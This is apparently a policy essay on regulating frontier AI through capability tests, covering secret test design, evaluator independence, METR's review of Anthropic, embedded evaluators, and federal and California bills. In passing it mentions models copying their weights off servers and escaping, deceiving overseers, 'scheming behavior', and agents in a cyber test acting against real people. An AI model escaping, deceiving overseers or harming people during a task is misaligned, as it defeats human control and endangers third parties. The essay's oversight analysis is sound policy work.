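Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train around, but companies have a right to know what the law requires of them. The regulator can resolve most of this conflict by publishing the threshold, the abilities tested, the scoring method and some sample tasks, and keeping only the actual questions secret, as in student exams. The classified American threshold for cyber capabilities would be much harder to defend as law.

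If testers send secret questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The regulator must either run the model on computers it controls, which requires the developer to hand over its most valuable property, the model weights, or treat each question as public after using it. Large developers submit models more often, so they would learn more about the test than small ones if the questions stayed the same.

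A company that crosses the threshold also needs a way to challenge the result without seeing the questions. An independent examiner could check the questions for errors, and the regulator could publish them after retiring them. A second test with fresh questions is also fair if the regulator combines the two results. On a test of 100 tasks with a threshold of 50%, a model whose true success rate is 55% has about a 13% chance of falling below the threshold by luck. If its developer could take three tests and keep the lowest score, the chance would be about 35%.

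### Who updates the threshold

At the current pace, a time horizon grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year, so a number in a statute would soon be out of date. Legislators can delegate the number to a regulator, as the EU has done with its compute threshold, but they should keep the political choices. They would name the abilities in the statute and decide how much risk is tolerable or how many months of warning the public should have. The regulator would set the number, and a standards body could write the test procedure.

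A statute could even prescribe the formula. If it required W months of warning, the regulator would set

threshold = dangerous level / 2^(W/D)

and recalculate it whenever D changed. Suppose W is six months and experts consider a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, dangerous. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the threshold is about 50 hours, slightly above the working week that recent models can handle. If the doubling time halved, it would drop to 16 hours, and the law would cover models that companies had already released. The regulator would need a transitional rule for them, and the threshold would no longer single out the most dangerous models. But the formula would at least make that problem visible early.

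Updates can also raise a threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that a given ability becomes less dangerous if society strengthens its defences. Companies will press for higher thresholds, and they know more about the models than the regulator does. Lorica thinks that developers should not write their own rules, although regulators will need their technical input. One safeguard would be to let the regulator lower a threshold at once for a limited period, but require it to publish its reasons and consult before raising one.

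Standards bodies are slower, and companies often supply most of their experts. These bodies are better suited to questions whose answers change less quickly than the level itself, such as how to log a test run or how many attempts to allow. The Shanghai researchers finished their two rounds of testing less than seven months apart and dated the second edition two weeks after the later round ended, so a technical body can work at roughly the speed required if it doesn't need everyone's agreement.

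### Mistakes and company size

A false alarm hurts a small developer more in proportion to its size. Imagine that one costs $2 million in extra tests and delays a release by two months. The tests would take 0.4% of yearly revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, and 10% at a start-up that brings in $20 million. If the start-up has one product and enough cash for a year, the delay uses up a sixth of that time, while a large company can keep selling its older models.

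A regulator should delay a model when the probability of danger, q, exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the cost of a false alarm and H is the harm from a missed danger. With lost revenue as a rough measure of C, this rule gives small developers a stricter threshold than large ones when the potential harm is the same. A two-month delay might cost a large company $1 billion and a start-up $3 million. If a missed danger would do $20 billion of harm in either case, the regulator should delay the large company's model once the probability of danger exceeds 4.8%, and the start-up's once it exceeds 0.015%. The calculation leaves out the competition that the public loses if the start-up fails, which could be worth far more than $3 million.

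The harm from failing to detect an ability also depends on which ability it is. A model that can automate research is less dangerous at a company with few chips, because it cannot run many experiments there, so a law could reasonably set a higher threshold for self-improvement at small developers. The exfiltration threshold should be the same for everyone, because an escaped model is equally dangerous whoever trained it, and a small company may have weaker security. The state could help small developers by paying for their exfiltration tests and testing their models first.

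## Who tests, when, and what crossing the line sets off

A regulator that tests a small developer's model may need little more than the weights and some computing power. At the largest companies, testers also need internal records, unreleased models and conversations with staff, all of which the company controls. Almost every tester therefore depends on the developer for wages, fees or access.

### The developer and the evaluators it hires

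Developers run most of the tests on their own models, which lets them start as soon as training ends and keep secrets inside the company. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which results to dismiss as inconclusive and what to publish. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could check that argument only because Anthropic had chosen to write it down and share it.

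An evaluator hired by the developer adds a second opinion, but has a financial reason to keep the developer as a client. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which companies could pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would stop an evaluator from earning more for a favourable report, but the company could still choose a different evaluator the following year. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a client, and the client has a 10% chance of leaving each year if the reports are mild and a 40% chance if they are harsh. On average, the contract would last ten years and bring in $20 million with mild reports, but last two and a half years and bring in $5 million with harsh ones. A law could remove most of this difference by having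 companies pay into a common fund and letting a public body assign the evaluators.

The White House has chosen to let frontier developers hire their own external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for doing so, less than four weeks after the piece was written. Developers may sign contracts by then, but the audits will take longer, since METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. California's legislators had earlier removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

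### Access and redaction at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can be financially independent and still depend on the company. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for the eleven weeks. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations and that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. It could study the company's scores for those models, but could not check whether better elicitation would have raised them.

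Anthropic could also redact any non-public information before publication. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to stop other developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and added that the details had commercial value. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

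Anthropic's reason is serious, because a public account of which techniques speed up research could help other companies reach the same threshold sooner, which a trigger for self-improvement should prevent. But it also means that public evidence will tend to be thinnest when research has sped up the most. If a new technique doubled the pace of research, the data on it would be the best proof that the company had crossed the threshold, and also the information a competitor would most like to have.

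The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and its team was not unanimous about the result. Other experts might have reached a different figure from the same data, but outsiders cannot check this.

A law could solve much of this problem, because Anthropic's reason applies to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to a regulator. Medicines regulators routinely read trade secrets that they don't publish. A statute could give the regulator the unredacted report, let a second team examine it in confidence, and require a public list of what the company had withheld. METR's terms allowed something like this list. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it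 could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A company's right to veto a review is worse than a right to redact it, because a veto may hide that the review existed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not. If a company vetoed the three harshest of ten reviews, the public would see seven fairly favourable ones. After an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. That would be an improvement, but a company that sets the terms itself can later reverse them.

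### Testers the state appoints

California's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would place state-assigned "embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had earlier called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. An evaluator inside the company can follow a model from training onwards instead of receiving it a few days before release. If the state makes the assignments, the evaluator also doesn't lose business by writing a harsh report.

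The main weakness of embedding evaluators is that they may come to share the assumptions of the staff they inspect, and some will hope for a job at the company. For this reason, American nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can be stationed at one power plant. Rotation will be harder in AI because few people have the skills. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how small the field is. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias, but a law that relies on embedded evaluators should make them wait before working for a company they have inspected.

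The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Verification is still weak, and the report urges California to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations.

Government institutes could do the testing themselves. Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can use classified information about attackers, and they don't have to win business from the companies they test. But governments want their own companies to succeed, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. An institute without legal powers also needs the companies' goodwill to get access. Institutes can cause harm themselves, too. In August, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people.

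Legislators could combine these testers so that none has to do everything. For example, the developer might run 200 tests, and an embedded evaluator might repeat 20 of them, chosen at random after the developer submits its results. If the developer had understated the model's score on 20 of the 200, the evaluator would have about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the understated tests. Whether the evaluator would then notice the understatement depends on how well they elicit the model's abilities.

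### Why a test at release comes too late

In most debates about testing, people assume that it happens just before release. That timing suits dangers that come from customers, such as help with biological weapons, because customers first get the model at release. Self-improvement begins earlier, when the developer's own researchers start to use the model.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to its researchers in February and releases it in August. If AI has doubled the company's pace, it makes as much progress in those six months of internal use as it once made in a year. By August the researchers may be working with the model's successor, so a test at release would examine a model that no longer does the company's most important work. A trigger at release would also not apply to models that never reach customers, including several in METR's data on Anthropic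 and the unreleased prototype that was the main attacker in the Hugging Face incident. Exfiltration and deception of overseers can also happen during internal use.

Before training, there is no model to test. Developers can extrapolate from smaller models, but abilities sometimes jump, and a company would have little reason to make a forecast that stopped its own project. A rule at this stage works better if inputs trigger it, such as the number of chips in a training run.

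Testing before internal use would come at the right time for all three abilities, but it would delay researchers' access to new models. If a company gives its staff a new model every two months and the tests take two weeks, its researchers will spend almost a quarter of their time waiting for a finished model, or nearly half if there is a new model every month. A regulator could reduce the delay by requiring a few quick tests of engineering, stealth and escape first, then letting staff use the model in an isolated environment until the slower tests were complete.

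Even a thorough test before internal use would need follow-up tests, because better scaffolds can raise a model's abilities months later. Nor can any test of a single model measure how fast the whole company is progressing, which embedded evaluators could track continuously.

### Four bills in Congress

If a tester found that an unreleased model could copy its weights off a protected server and keep the copy running elsewhere, the consequences would differ greatly between the bills before Congress.

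The oldest of them is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote a year later. As introduced, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and creates a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and "scheming behavior", which covers deceiving the people in charge. A developer that deployed a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require developers to pass the tests. The finding about the escaped copy would go into the government's data and its advice to Congress, and would not by itself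 stop the release.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the other three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version from July, which based duties on the developer's size and included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, but the bill has no binding federal safety standards. The government could block the model in the example, but it would have to justify the decision without citing a standard, and the developer could not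 have known in advance which result would lead to a block.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Delay or doubt would therefore keep the model off the market. Independent organisations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising the Trump administration's current approach, although the president's June order on cyber capabilities is voluntary on paper. The licence requirement would keep the model in the example from reaching customers, but it alone would not stop the company's own staff from using it.

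Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment, so the evaluators could discover an escape before researchers began to use the model. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

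Hashim and colleagues consider this bill the strongest of the three and the first to deal directly with self-improvement. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the inputs to their development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Legislators would not have to define recursive self-improvement in the statute, but CAISI would have to decide, for example, whether oversight is meaningful when one employee approves an experiment every minute.

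The draft's weakness is its timetable. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency powers as meant for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". They might not cover a model that speeds up research during those months, because the danger it poses may be serious but not immediate.

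Anthropic's draft bill has the same difficulty to a greater degree. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, which could include an escape. Self-improvement is not on the list, so even a tenfold acceleration would not be grounds for a block until it led to one of the listed dangers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are today. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June.

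### AB 1 and SB 27 in California

AB 1 would add inspectors to SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The heaviest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with few customers.

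Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or require a company to disclose information about it. For the model that escapes in a test, the assessment before internal use is the most important of these duties, because it applies even if nothing has gone wrong.

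Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day, would restrict frontier AI research without requiring a test result first. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. One caps the share of its computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research. The other is a waiting period after a model's weights last changed, during which the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways, or require a minimum share of computing power for safety.

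With a 90-day waiting period, a model that a company finished on 1 April could enter research on 30 June. If the company updated it on 1 June, researchers would have to wait until 30 August to use the new version, though they could use an unchanged copy of the old one from 30 June. Companies would therefore have to keep unchanged copies of their models for research.

SB 27 also bars a company from using a new model's output to "materially improve" frontier architectures or training processes. This covers far more than a model that designs its successor without human help. It would probably cover an agent that speeds up a training pipeline at an engineer's request or runs experiments under human direction. Such breadth would be hard to defend in a permanent ban but is more acceptable in a rule that only delays the use of each new model.

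The California package also includes a proposed temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Mowshowitz identifies the moratorium as a separate bill, SB 11. It needs a much more precise definition than a waiting period does, because a company that crosses the line has to stop altogether.

| Bill | What brings a model or company under it | Role of capability tests | Consequence |
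|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Government testing, which developers must undergo | Fines for deploying without taking part |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models, with duties by developer size in the original | Independent organisations test | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent organisations test | No release without approval |
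| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators test before internal and external use | Binding standards, blocks, limits on pace |
| AB 1 | 10^25 operations; $100 million a year on research for the heaviest duties | Assessment before internal use and release; embedded evaluators | Incident reports, emergency orders |
| SB 27 | 10^25 operations and $1 billion a year on research | Results go into public reports | Cap on research compute, waiting period |

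### The exemption for smaller models

Both of SB 27's limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, fear that companies could do their research with smaller models. They think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new model below the threshold could beat the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow.

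Whether it could depends on the size of the older model. Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient each year. A new model trained with almost 10^25 operations then matches one that took C operations and is L months old if

g^(L/12) ≥ C / 10^25.

For an older model trained with 10^26 operations, the right-hand side is 10. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the small model needs an advantage of about 25 months. If the pace of progress doubled while computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient each year, and the small model would need a little over eight months. At that rate, after a four-month wait, the small model would be as good as the older one only if the older one had been trained with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

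On these figures, a short waiting period would leave less room for evasion than Lifland and colleagues fear. But the formula leaves out that small models are cheaper to run, so a company can afford more copies of them. It also compares the two models only with each other, and once a model below 10^25 operations can do a researcher's job, the exemption will matter even if larger models are better.

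The definition of a covered company creates another gap. SB 27 applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting only work on models above 10^25 operations. A company with a $3 billion research budget could therefore avoid coverage by spending $2.1 billion of it on smaller models.

A capability test could close part of the gap. The simplest version would apply the waiting period to any model that reached a set score on research tasks, however little computing power its training took. But a large company trains many small models, and it would have to test them all to know which were covered. The engineering tests are also close to saturation, so legislators would struggle to choose a score that stayed useful.

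A comparison would work better than a fixed score. Before using a new model in research, a company could be required to test it against the best model already permitted for that use, on the same tasks and with the same running costs. If the new model did better, the company would have to wait to use it. The threshold would rise as better models were permitted, and the law could exempt small experiments, say those using less than 10^24 operations. Developers would still benefit from a low score, so an outside tester would have to elicit the new model's performance.

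No such test would close the gap that Lifland and colleagues describe for start-ups. As a customer, a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. If the start-up then sold its discoveries back to the developer, the wait and the cap would lose much of their effect. The law would also need a rule on such deals.

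### Cost, competition and enforcement

The companies in question can afford inspections, though they can object to the expense. A team of six embedded evaluators might cost $3 million a year, which is 3% of the research budget of a company just above AB 1's $100 million threshold and 0.3% of a $1 billion budget. Delay costs much more, particularly when two governments want to test the same model. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and that argument is stronger now that both California and the SAFE draft propose inspectors inside companies. The governments could address that concern by accepting each other's test results while keeping the right to set stricter consequences.

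Some critics expect rules for frontier developers to protect those companies from newcomers. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills place meaningful restrictions only on the frontier companies, which would put them at a disadvantage. This answers the objection well for SB 27, whose limits would apply only to companies spending at least $1 billion a year. It is less convincing for AB 1, whose heaviest duties apply at a tenth of that amount.

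The other worry is that developers the law doesn't cover will overtake those that obey it. Lifland and colleagues hope, quite optimistically, that SB 27 might gain about a year for governments to agree on wider limits and researchers to work on safety. But if an uncovered rival were six months behind and kept its full pace while the law halved the leaders' pace, the rival would catch up in a year. Federal or international rules would therefore have to follow quickly, or the covered companies would give up their lead while others carried on at full pace.

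Mowshowitz quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bills, though they speak for themselves and not for their employers. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its proportional cap on computing power.

A proportional cap has odd effects. If the limit were 40%, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, while one with 100,000 chips could use 40,000. The larger company could also expand its research by buying more chips to serve customers. A fixed limit on the amount of research computing would avoid both effects, but would need regular updates as chips improved.

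Enforcement is the hardest problem. According to Lifland and colleagues, SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company could pick the method that gives the lowest research share. Independent verification of the companies' figures would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit them until then. Only the attorney general could seek fines, which could reach the greater of $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue per violation per day. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, $1 million a day would add less than 4% to its costs, so the deterrent effect of the fines depends largely on the unspecified percentage.

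The waiting period would be harder to check than the cap. Employees may legitimately run a new model to evaluate it or to work on safety, so an inspector would have to show that they had used it to improve training instead. Computer logs would help if they recorded which model ran, who started it and which files it changed. AB 1's embedded evaluators could inspect those logs, and its stronger whistleblower protection would make it safer for staff to report a breach. If legislators passed both bills, they could authorize the same evaluators to audit SB 27's compute figures from the first day, instead of waiting until October 2028.
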